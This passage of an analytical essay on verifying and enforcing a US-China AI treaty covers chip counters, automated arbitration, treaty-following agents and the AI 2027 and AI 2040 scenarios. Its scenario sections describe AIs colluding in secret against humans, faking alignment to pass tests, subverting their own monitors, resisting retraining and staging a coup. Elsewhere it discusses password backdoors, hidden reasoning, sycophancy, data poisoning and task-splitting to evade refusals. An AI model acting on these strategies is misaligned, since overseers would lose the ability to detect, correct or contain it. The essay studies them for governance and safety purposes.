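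However, a counter can't recognise a banned training run. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs 10²¹ from each chip if it is spread over 1,000 chips, but only 10¹⁹, or about seven hours' work, if it is spread over 100,000. An allowance small enough to interrupt the second run would also cause more than three interruptions a day on a busy chip running a chatbot. Inspectors would have to decide in advance which work to permit, and the chips would only enforce those decisions. Enforcement would be fast because people had already decided what to permit, but it would repeat any mistakes they had made. It would also work only if owners could not disable the counter, which is doubtful given the security of today's chips.

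Whoever controlled the permissions could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues include security features in chips among their six layers of verification, but they advise caution about any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement. For example, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Suppose three parties each hold a digital key, and each key has an independent 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands. If any one key can order a shutdown, the chance that someone can misuse the system is about 14%. Requiring two keys lowers it to about 0.7%, and requiring all three lowers it to about 0.01%. But requiring more keys also protects violators, because it makes justified shutdowns less likely. If each party independently approves a justified shutdown 80% of the time, at least two of the three will approve it about 90% of the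 time, and all three only about 51% of the time.

An agreement between only the United States and China has a more basic problem. If both governments must approve a shutdown, the violator can veto it, but if both must approve each renewal, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. One compromise would let either government order a short halt alone but require both to agree to extend it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives the head of its technical body a similar power to tighten the limits for 30 days. To prevent harassment, negotiators could also limit how often each side may order a halt, much as the exchanges let a 7% fall halt trading only once a day.

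### Automated arbitration

Forethought has sketched a system that would let AI make the final judgement as well. Parties to a contract would agree in advance to send disputes to an AI adjudicator with a reputation for fairness. Each side would submit evidence through a private channel, and the adjudicator would investigate disputed facts. Where possible, it would also carry out its decision, for example by releasing money the parties had deposited. The loser could appeal to a person, though Forethought expects this to be rare. People would also audit a sample of the decisions.

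Forethought mainly aims to make arbitration cheap enough for deals that are now too risky or expensive to enforce. It believes language models can already do much of the work at a basic level, but that difficult technical problems remain. Commercial disputes seem a reasonable place to start, since most wrong decisions would only transfer money, which could be returned on appeal.

Robodebt shows the danger of relying on appeals. Its victims could go to a tribunal, and some won, but the government did not change the rule for everyone else. Most people in the online system never reached a tribunal. A low number of appeals can therefore mean either that the decisions are good or that people have trouble challenging them. Forethought's sample audits would help distinguish these, because auditors could choose cases without waiting for a complaint. The timing of the penalty also matters. The Royal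 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials not collect a debt while the recipient is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to.

Governments can appeal more easily than welfare recipients can, but they can also more easily ignore a decision they dislike. An AI adjudicator could transfer a deposit a state had already paid, but it could not force a nuclear power to pay more. Automated arbitration would therefore suit minor breaches of an AI treaty that have agreed penalties, such as a late declaration or a delayed inspection. Governments would still handle accusations of secretly building superintelligence.

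### When a machine would have to judge

The case for machine-speed judgement is strongest in emergencies where stopping everything would itself do great harm. Suppose an AI system is sending thousands of false commands to a country's power grid. Shutting down the grid would achieve the attack's aim. The defenders must separate hostile commands from ordinary ones within seconds, and a fixed rule may not be enough, because the attacker can learn the rule and stay within it. A capable AI model might recognise an attack that no one had planned for. Waiting for a person to confirm each decision would also cause harm, and the person might just approve whatever the model recommended.

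How sure the model should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *D* be the damage that immediate action would prevent if the attack is real, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. On average, acting immediately does less harm than waiting when the probability of a real attack is greater than

C / (C + D)

If disconnecting a machine by mistake costs $50,000 and waiting during a real attack costs $5 million, the defenders should disconnect it even if the chance of an attack is only about 1%. They should be at least 99% sure before launching a military strike if striking the wrong country would be 100 times as bad as waiting. A model's estimate is unlikely to be that reliable for a kind of attack nobody has seen before.

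The model would also have to be honest about that estimate. A disloyal model could let an attack through by understating the probability, or provoke a war by overstating it, and people would find out only afterwards. Its record in ordinary incidents would offer limited reassurance because, as Carlsmith warns, a power-seeking system might do routine work well and sabotage only what mattered to it. If the model protected systems that two rivals shared, each would want proof that it did not favour the other.

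This is a much higher standard than a circuit breaker has to meet, and the argument for trustworthy AI is strongest here. Governments can lower the standard by restricting what the model may do. If it can only isolate a few machines for several minutes, with a record for people to review, even a disloyal model can do only limited damage. Governments could also make sure that hospitals and power stations can run for a while without networked AI, so that operators can stop a suspicious system before they know what it is doing. The backup equipment and trained staff would have to be in place before an emergency, and would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

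## AI agents built to obey treaties

States could also try to prevent violations by using AI agents that refuse to commit them. In *Treaty-Following AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that carry out a state's orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent would check only its own actions, unlike the AI that enforces a US-China treaty in the fictional scenario AI 2027. A treaty could then rely on fewer inspectors, but only if the agents behave as promised.

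### From obeying the law to obeying a treaty

The idea of building AI agents to obey treaties grew out of work on law-following AI. An early forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defined this as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules", which need not include every law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) developed the concept into a legal proposal. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that loyally serve their principal (the person or body giving them orders) and break the law whenever the principal would benefit. In one of their fictional examples, a US president orders military AI agents to assassinate an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused the order. They therefore propose that officials must show that an agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive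 government role.

Maas and Olasunkanmi apply this to international agreements. Their scheme combines the agents with an "AI-guiding treaty", a text that limits what the agents may do, and with institutions such as a tribunal that settles what the text means. They focus on agents that states deploy and on new treaties about AI, but think the method might later extend to export controls or the laws of war.

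The treaty would be a technical limit on which goals and actions an AI agent accepts. This design does not assume that the agent respects the law or fears punishment. AI companies already do something similar when they train models to follow a written document, such as the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its model Claude.

### One order, from request to refusal

Suppose two countries, A and B, sign a treaty that forbids their AI agents from disrupting each other's "civilian electricity networks". During a crisis, an officer in A orders an agent to shut down a substation that powers a naval base in B. The substation also supplies a nearby town. Under the scheme Maas and Olasunkanmi outline, the agent would handle the order roughly as follows.

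1. It looks for possible conflicts with the treaty, both in the order and in the steps needed to carry it out.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers plausible readings. "Civilian" might cover any network that serves civilians, or only networks with no military use.
3. If the text doesn't settle the question, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as the tribunal's rulings.
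4. It estimates the chance that the attack would be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. It carries out the order or refuses. If it refuses, it can suggest an alternative, such as disabling equipment inside the base.

The agent would do this legal analysis in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Fully analyzing every action would be slow and expensive, so the agent might use quick judgement for routine tasks, look up how other agents handled similar cases, or ask a specialist legal agent.

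If the agent puts the chance of a breach at 60% and the treaty allows at most 5%, it refuses to attack, even if nobody would ever trace the attack to A. By contrast, if the attack were worth $1 billion to A and exposure would cost A $5 billion, a henchman would attack whenever the chance of exposure was below 20%.

Under a 5% limit, an agent that carries out 100 borderline orders, each with a 5% chance of being a breach, will commit about five breaches on average. But a much stricter limit would make the agent refuse many lawful orders. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. Negotiators would have to decide how many wrongful attacks they would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal.

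An officer might also get around the refusal by dividing the work among several agents. One could map the substation, another could write the software, and a third could send the command. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might conclude that its own part was legal, even if it recognised that the combined result was not. The treaty could require a coordinating agent to judge the whole operation, but the officer could then coordinate the agents himself.

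### What the proposal is meant to solve

Henchmen would make treaties harder to trust even if no government ordered a breach. A henchman working for state A might attack state B because it judged that A would benefit, and B could not easily tell this from an attack that A had ordered. Henchmen would also lack a human official's fear of prosecution or foreign sanctions. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. A government that intended to comply with a treaty would therefore struggle to prove it. Using agents that refused to break the treaty would help it do so, and Maas and Olasunkanmi hope such agents would also overcome three other obstacles to agreement.

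Intrusive monitoring could expose military secrets. If state A's AI agents reliably refused illegal orders, state B would only need to know that A was using such agents, and could do so without reading A's orders.

Another obstacle is that countries may not keep their promises. A country that leads in AI might offer to share the economic gains with rivals in return for their cooperation, but the rivals may doubt that it will still pay once it is far ahead. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty-following agents could make such promises nearly irrevocable. The agent would need standing authority over the money, because a government could break its promise by never ordering the payment, which would leave the agent no illegal order to refuse. The government would also have to leave the agent switched on. The recipients would soon notice a missed payment but might have no way to make the government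 pay.

The remaining obstacle is that agents may exploit loopholes. A treaty-following agent is supposed to consider the treaty's purpose as well as its exact words. Since AI can read very long documents, negotiators could also write more detailed treaties, with separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, and search the text for loopholes before signing. Still, *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that law-following agents will have strong incentives to find legal ways to reach their goals. An agent that is loyal to its government but has to obey the rules has more reason to look for gaps in them than a henchman that can ignore them.

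### Interpreting the treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the usual rules for interpreting treaties. The United States has not ratified it, but the State Department has repeatedly described it as a statement of existing law. The convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see no rule against an AI agent interpreting one to guide its own conduct. The agent's reading would not bind anyone else.

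Article 31 requires an interpreter to read the words in good faith, with their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the preamble to the treaty between A and B lists keeping essential services running during a crisis as an aim, the substation is probably protected. The agent must also consider later agreements between the two countries, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 lets the agent consult the records of the negotiations.

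Past practice is a weak point because someone can fake the evidence of it. If A and B had both attacked shared substations before without protest, this might suggest that the treaty doesn't protect such substations. A could try to create that impression by flooding the internet with false reports of such attacks. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In tests, leading chatbots later repeated its false stories at least 33% of the time. The same method might distort an agent's view of how states have behaved, although those stories were political rather than legal. The obvious defence is to let the agents use only records that both countries have authenticated.

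Honest agents could also disagree about what a treaty means. A government's lawyers often choose a defensible reading that favours their client, even if a neutral judge would prefer another, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think states will want their agents to do the same. A's agent might then decide that a substation serving a base in B is not civilian, while B's agent decides that an identical substation in A is. Both agents could be following the treaty in some sense, but it would give B little protection.

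Article 31 also allows the parties to give a term a special meaning, so A and B could define "civilian" themselves. They could also set up an arbitral body to rule on hypothetical cases before any real order arrives. If it had already ruled that shared substations were protected, A's agent would have much less room to favour A. People would have the final say on what the treaty means, although an agent would still apply it to each order, possibly in seconds and in secret. The arbitrators might also drift from what the countries intended, which could lead one of them to withdraw.

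### Who answers for the agent

Under the law-following proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights. Maas and Olasunkanmi would instead hold the state responsible for what its agents do. Making agents legal persons in international law could weaken the treaty by letting a state distance itself legally from its own agent. A new set of liability rules for AI would avoid this problem but might take too long to negotiate.

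Maas and Olasunkanmi rely on articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, which states and courts widely accept as a statement of customary law. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct it directs or controls, whatever it intended. An agent that runs on a state's computers and follows its orders seems to fit this description. However, the commission's commentary requires an act of the state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". They think it may be enough that a person deployed or instructed the agent, but some scholars believe that existing law does not cover such agents.

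A and B could settle the matter by accepting responsibility for their agents in the treaty itself. Without such a clause, a sophisticated agent might also reason that the treaty did not apply to it because it was neither a state nor a state official.

A would then be responsible even if its agent had attacked the substation against orders. But B would first have to show that the agent belonged to A, and cyberattacks are often hard to trace. State responsibility therefore deters breaches that are easy to attribute, such as a missed payment, better than it deters covert ones.

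### Obeying when it is costly

For B to rely on A's agents, at least three things must be true.

- The agents obey the treaty even when this is costly to A.
- A cannot secretly retrain them or change their instructions.
- B can confirm that the approved agents are the ones A actually uses.

For an AI agent, understanding a treaty may be the easier part of obeying it. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the Jessup competition, an international contest in which law students argue a fictional case. Judges gave the briefs average to superior scores, including a few that were nearly perfect, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Models have become much more capable since then.

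It is harder to know why an agent reached its conclusion. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law. The models described the correct method for identifying such law but had not used that method to reach their answers. Common training methods also encourage models to agree with their users, so A's agent might decide that the substation was a lawful target because the officer clearly wanted it to be. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad reasoning, it may learn to hide the reasoning.

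Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that the agents of 2025 were probably too unreliable for their scheme, and that it depends on further research into lasting controls on AI behaviour. Their main reply is that A and B may not need to understand an agent's reasoning. They could test it on many cases until both accepted its answers, much as people assess judges by whether their rulings are consistent and impartial. Experienced lawyers could continue to review its decisions, and people would keep final authority over interpretation.

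Testing could reveal many honest mistakes, but it would take a lot of cases. If an agent makes no errors in 3,000 independent tests, the testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. Even then, an agent that made 100,000 similar decisions a year might commit up to 100 breaches. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real orders and that the agent can't tell them apart. Wartime orders would probably be the hardest to imitate, and wartime is when A would gain most from a breach.

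Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, make the more basic objection that a language model predicts text rather than weighing legal risk as a judge would, so asking it to police itself is only "advanced prompt engineering". They prefer access controls, which limit the tools and systems an agent can reach. Their practical advice is sound, though whether a model deliberates like a judge seems less important than whether it reliably refuses illegal actions. A could block its agents from connecting to listed hospitals and power stations in B, and the block would work whatever the agents concluded about the law. It would be less useful for unlisted targets, or for a substation that was protected only in some circumstances. A would also control the list, so B would still need a way to check it.

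### Secret retraining and substitution

A company that trains a model to follow its rules usually wants the training to work, but a state that has signed a treaty might want its agent to break the treaty when doing so suits the state. The state could retrain the agent to obey any order containing a secret password, or leave the model unchanged and alter the hidden instructions it receives.

Comparing the model's weights with an approved copy would reveal retraining, but not changes to its instructions or the software around it. Legitimate updates would change the model too, so each new version would need approval. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having treaty-following agents ensure that their successors also follow the treaty. But they warn that this might require giving the agents so much access and authority that a misaligned one could do serious damage.

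Carl Shulman suggested that military AI should resist unlawful attempts to reprogram it. This would be risky, because an agent that can stop its owner from corrupting it may also be able to block repairs. Making retraining visible to the other country therefore seems safer than making the agent resist it.

Substitution may be even easier. A could show B its approved agent, then give the attack order to a different one. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention that a state could use secret data centres, or agents nominally run by private companies. They think a state would struggle to hide data centres from its rivals. That may be true of large ones, but a single cyberattack might not need one. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and those could probably run a capable open model. A could also use human hackers, since the limits on its agents would not apply to them.

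Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest, among other measures, requiring all approved agents to connect regularly to a certified server. The server could compare a random sample of their legal judgements with those of a third party's agent, or block actions that would break the treaty. B would have to authenticate this server inside A's military network, a problem that warhead inspectors have not solved even for much simpler devices. The third party's agent would see some of A's secret orders, and both countries would have to trust it. The scheme would therefore bring back much of the intrusive monitoring it was meant to avoid. It would also miss any agent that never connected to the server.

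### Is a text an easier target?

Treaty-following AI is a form of alignment in which the treaty's text is part of the target. *Law-Following AI* describes law-following agents as generally aligned with their principal's intentions but also constrained to obey the law. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI systems will obey any particular set of constraints. A governance-first plan that relied on treaty-following agents would therefore presuppose alignment, as critics of such plans allege.

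A treaty's text makes part of the problem easier because it at least partly answers the question of how an AI agent should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) separates that question from the technical problem of making AI behave that way. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues add that laws are usually more precise than moral principles, come from recognised sources and have procedures for settling disputes. Two governments with very different values can agree on a list of protected power stations without agreeing on ethics. But an agent could obey the list perfectly and still do great harm in ways the treaty doesn't mention, so Kolt and colleagues treat obedience to law as a minimum standard for AI.

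Training agents to obey treaties poses much the same technical problem as other alignment work. Developers would use similar methods, and Kolt and colleagues list many failures of those methods, including models that deceive users, recognise safety tests or conceal their misalignment. It is easier to test whether an agent avoids a short list of forbidden acts than whether it behaves well in general, and access controls can help block those acts. But the agent must obey a rule that its owner may want it to break, and a rival must be able to confirm that the agent obeys it.

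A government that intends to keep its promises could use such agents much more easily. It could test them, restrict their access and have its own lawyers review their decisions without revealing anything to a rival. This would make accidental breaches less likely, including attacks that an agent launched on its own initiative. B would benefit from fewer such incidents, but it would still need inspections or intelligence to find out whether A had kept other agents to carry out orders that the approved ones refused.

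## Two scenarios of a US-China agreement: AI 2027 and AI 2040

A treaty-following agent would belong to one state and check only its own actions. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published two scenarios in which AI helps keep the peace on a much larger scale. In *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, American and Chinese AI systems design a single AI to enforce a treaty between their countries. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, starts with a treaty that people and fairly simple equipment could police, and gives AI comparable powers only at the end. *AI 2027* is a forecast, whereas the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* presents the later scenario as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for.

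### How Consensus-1 comes about

*AI 2027* has two endings, and Consensus-1, which enforces the US-China treaty, appears in both. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2027 OpenBrain's safety team sees signs that Agent-4, the company's best AI researcher, is misaligned. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear but do not solve the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. OpenBrain has three older models monitor Agent-5, but two are too weak to keep up and the third is Agent-4 itself. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system.

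In AI 2027, officials come to trust Agent-5 because it gives excellent advice and nothing goes visibly wrong. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. By 2029 both countries have built up huge arsenals. The two sides' AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against humanity. They then propose replacing themselves with Consensus-1, an AI that would supposedly want America, China and everyone else to flourish.

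The leaders have understandable reasons to accept the deal. It ends an arms race, and both countries' AIs help design the new model and its chips, so neither side seems to depend on the other's goodwill. International monitors watch the United States replace its old chips. They can confirm that the replacement took place, but they can't check the goals of Consensus-1, which it has inherited from its two misaligned designers. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

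The slowdown ending is more informative about trust between rivals, because only one of the designers is misaligned. OpenBrain takes more care and eventually builds Safer-4, which is aligned with its American owners. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, only pretends to be aligned. American diplomats say they can prove this if China gives them access to the model's weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. They agree to tests that Safer-4 designed, and have older models build and run them in Chinese data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has been in charge of security there. The American warning is correct, but China's leaders cannot check it without relying on either the Americans or DeepCent-2.

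In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to help Safer-4 by betraying China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs draft a public peace treaty and design its enforcement so that it also carries out their private bargain. Consensus-1, the AI that enforces the treaty, must put that duty above any later order or attempt to retrain it, and the new chips can run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Both governments accept, partly because the AIs convince them that each side can verify the other's compliance. Around 2030, a coup that the AIs have planned for years topples the Chinese government.

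Such a treaty enforcer would have advantages if its designers were aligned. *AI 2027* points out that once developers can align a superintelligence to a company's rules, they can also align it to a treaty. Cheating would be risky even before every chip had been replaced. Suppose each country has 100 units of AI infrastructure, 30 of which already run the treaty's AI. A country that broke the agreement would have 70 units on its side and 130 against it. But this scheme only works once someone has solved alignment, so it doesn't help governments that want a treaty to gain time to solve it.

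AI 2027 is fiction and recommends neither of its endings. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which may have made the story more realistic but can't show how likely it is. Perhaps its most useful detail is a chance the two governments miss in the slowdown ending. Before the treaty, engineers think that tamper-resistant devices and regular inspections could probably verify an agreement, but the governments do nothing because neither is convinced or wants to be seen giving in.

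### Plan A starts by counting chips

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and parts of Plan A, summarises the newer scenario in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China, which agrees partly because it is losing the race. The two countries expect each other to cheat, so they begin with something they can count.

1. They take joint control of new chips and let the factories supply only licensed customers.
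2. They locate the existing chips, mainly by finding large data centres and following sales records.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is still a concern. *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. On the assumptions used earlier for the draft treaty to halt AI development, that many chips could together exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour.

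Plan A can tolerate a secret project of this size because it doesn't stop AI development altogether. The monitored companies would have far more chips and keep improving their models, so a secret project would struggle to overtake them. Plan A also calls for progress to come mainly from adding chips rather than from better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. It estimates that cheats would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

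That calculation, and so the estimate of a decade, depends on nobody finding a much better algorithm. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* points out that a human brain may need only about one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) per second, so the hidden chips could match more than a million brains if someone learned to use their computing power as efficiently as a brain uses its own.

### Telling use from training

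According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world would stop training new models while the governments negotiated permanent rules. Data centres could keep running finished models (inference), so the monitoring equipment would have to distinguish inference from training without exposing the operator's secrets.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describe a design that could do this. It resembles the design by Harack and colleagues, in which an operator commits to its records before anyone asks to see them.

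1. Devices on the network copy the data that enters and leaves the chips.
2. The operator keeps the copy and gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to it.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the records at random.
4. The operator enters those records into an isolated computer, which repeats the calculation and compares the results.
5. The inspectors receive only an answer in a format that both sides have agreed.

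The isolated computer may run a language model, but only to check whether the same input produces the same output. Inspectors don't rely on the model's judgment, so it doesn't have to be honest. Random checks also work better here than in the search for one hidden violation among 10,000 workloads, because a training run involves an enormous number of small calculations. If inspectors repeat one calculation in a million, an operator that fakes a million of them has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that fakes 10 million has less than a 0.01% chance.

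Slow cables, one of the draft treaty's simpler tools, would make secret training even harder. A link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours to send one full update to the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored as one byte each. Some newer training methods send compressed updates much less often, so slow cables might not be enough on their own.

The equipment isn't ready, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to develop. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The cost seems manageable. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo and his host discuss an initial cost of less than $10 billion, after which monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Until the equipment was ready, governments would have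 to rely on human inspectors or keep chips switched off, as in the draft treaty.

Even if such equipment worked perfectly, an approved model could still do banned research for its users, which is the same gap the draft treaty leaves. Plan A would also keep customers' conversations private. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that the same records could show whether people were using a model for banned purposes. Reading them all is probably the first task for which Plan A might need an AI auditor.

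### Research in the open

Plan A would give the companies' own research much less privacy. They would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, and show what was happening in their research data centres. Kokotajlo argues that this would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let the public see which values developers were giving their models. It would also reduce the need for AI auditors that read secrets, because the companies would have fewer of them.

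Openness should also discourage companies from investing in new algorithms, since competitors could copy the results. Critics doubt that it would discourage them enough. One of their arguments is that researchers like to publish and may work harder if they can. A podcaster commenting on the launch post reports that Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project found this argument compelling. Dean accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

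Regulation may be too slow. Another commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new dataset. Academics notice that the company's model seems smarter and alert the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time officials contact their Indian counterparts, several companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest the method makes models more likely to scheme. The regulator takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The commenter expects this kind of regulation to slow progress by no more than a factor of two, even if officials have good AI assistants.

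The story is fictional, but no simple device could detect that a new dataset had made a model more deceptive. Plan A would therefore need either faster officials or reliable AI analysis well before AI was due to be trusted with anything important.

### More responsibility as evidence grows

Plan A addresses the circular problem that a slowdown needs trustworthy AI and trustworthy AI needs a slowdown. It begins with a slowdown that requires little trust in AI, then uses the time gained to produce evidence about more capable systems. The table shows how AI's role would grow, based on the accounts by Alexander and Kokotajlo.

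| Period | What AI does | Evidence about the AI by then | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Nothing essential to the chip count | None needed | The two governments |
| Early 2030s | Advises voters and officials through forecasts | Presumably its record on earlier questions | Voters and politicians |
| Mid-2030s | Watches other AIs for suspicious behaviour | Attacks by test teams, readable reasoning, experiments on deliberately misaligned models | People, once an AI raises an alarm |
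| Later 2030s | Does most alignment research | The same tests, plus training meant to make it honest | People, with growing help from AI |
| About 2040 | Controls nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power | Ideally a mathematical proof that it is aligned | AI on these matters, people on ordinary policy |

In the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models were about as capable as the best human experts, and have vast numbers of them work on alignment. The models might still be misaligned, so the plan relies on containment. Guards would search people who entered or left the data centres, and the network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor every action and report anything suspicious to people.

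Containment would be difficult to combine with useful work. Copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters out of a data centre would take about 25 years over a connection of 10 kilobits a second. But a million copies of the model that each wrote 100 words or word fragments a second would need roughly 3 gigabits a second, which is fast enough to send the whole model out in about 40 minutes. A data centre that served customers at that scale could no longer rely on slow connections to contain the model, and its operators would also have to check that the outgoing data were answers.

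The AI monitors would have to be more trustworthy than the network devices because, like AI auditors, they could do harm by staying silent. Using monitors from rival developers should help, but in both endings of *AI 2027* the American and Chinese models make secret deals despite coming from rival companies. Those models are superintelligent, and Alexander accepts that the controls in Plan A wouldn't contain a superintelligence. He thinks they could contain human-level models, which is why the plan stops at that level.

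The kind of evidence also matters because, as Kokotajlo warns, intelligent models could recognise that they are misaligned and hide it until they no longer need to. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people trust Consensus-1 more each week that it doesn't betray them, although it is only waiting until it is sure to win. Suppose people start by giving an AI a 50% chance of being disloyal. If a disloyal AI would behave perfectly for a year, a year of perfect behaviour should leave their estimate at 50%. If it would instead fail each of five independent tests half the time, passing all five should lower the estimate to about 3%. Plan A's pause is useful only if researchers can develop tests that a disloyal AI would sometimes fail.

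Alignment research done by AI is harder to check than monitoring done by AI, because a disloyal AI could propose a flawed method that looks sound. Plan A would first use contained models to make their successors more honest, then trust the successors with more of the work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes one threshold for a handover, when AI can automate both AI research and continuing technical safety work, but finds the explanation for stopping at that point rather fuzzy.

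The final stage gives AI powers much like those of Consensus-1. Presidents would still make ordinary decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. Alexander also expects different countries' AIs to settle conflicts over values through bargaining that people could not follow, which is how DeepCent-2 betrayed China in AI 2027. Plan A avoids the same outcome only if both countries' AIs are aligned by then and both governments can confirm it.

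The plan offers little on how people would confirm that an AI has good ethical judgement. When a commenter raised this on the launch post, one of the authors agreed that such competence might not come automatically and wished they had thought about it more carefully. The author hoped years of work with human-level AIs would bring progress.

### How much trust remains

Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning that each country would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy.

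*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* offers a good solution to the problem of trusting the verification devices. Both sides need to trust only some simple analogue parts that they can inspect. Repeated calculations and cross-checks protect the rest, so neither country has to take the results from a rival's chip on trust. This avoids much of the difficulty that warhead inspectors had with a single device that both sides had to trust. The isolated computer remains a weak point, since the inspectors rely on it to report accurately and the operator relies on it not to leak information.

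Plan A also relies less on declarations and inspectors than Friedman suggests. Officials would compare each declaration with records from chip factories, and the plan assumes that some chips stay hidden. Each government would send its own auditors, so neither would have to trust a neutral body. Friedman's objection is more convincing about classification and evidence. No device can decide whether an unusual training method breaks the rules, and two governments looking at the same accurate record may disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for detailing how to make computing visible without including any procedures for making decisions.

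Friedman adds that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power change. The authors recognise that the deal might collapse and try to make a collapse less dangerous. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's with less risk of a world war. Either method would deprive both countries of the chips they had added since the agreement, so a renewed race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

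These measures rely on people and fairly simple machines instead of AI judges, so the technology depends less on trust. But they also give the two governments more opportunities to harm each other, because either could use a switch meant to punish cheating to cripple a rival that is keeping the agreement. Permissions that governments might build into chips carry the same risk.

### Leaders who explain the evidence away

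Accurate evidence helps only if leaders act on it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls Plan A the strongest proposal so far for slowing the race to superintelligence, but argues that its main weakness is people's conduct rather than technology. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, the same critic says that one of the plan's own appendices shows how the people in charge can explain away evidence. OpenBrain's committee does this in *AI 2027* when it accepts quick fixes for Agent-4. Robodebt shows that real officials can ignore legal warnings for years even when no AI is influencing them.

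The authors only partly answer this objection. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario assumes the United States makes wise decisions while other countries behave realistically. Publishing research would help, because outside scientists and foreign governments could challenge a convenient explanation. AI forecasters might also persuade voters that ignoring a warning was dangerous. But people would have to trust the forecasters, and a leader who can dismiss a safety test can also dismiss a forecast.

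The authors put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He still prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He now favours starting with American regulation and then inviting China to match it, which would let the United States slow down before the two countries had built a complete verification system.

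Time pressure could undermine the principle of trusting AI only when the evidence is good enough. Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but Alexander argues that it could not last forever. Treaties collapse, as New START did after tensions over Ukraine. A secret project might catch up after a decade or more, and cheaper training would eventually let people build dangerous models on equipment that nobody could track. By 2040 the two governments might have a failing treaty and only weak evidence that their AIs are trustworthy, and they could be tempted to hand over power anyway.

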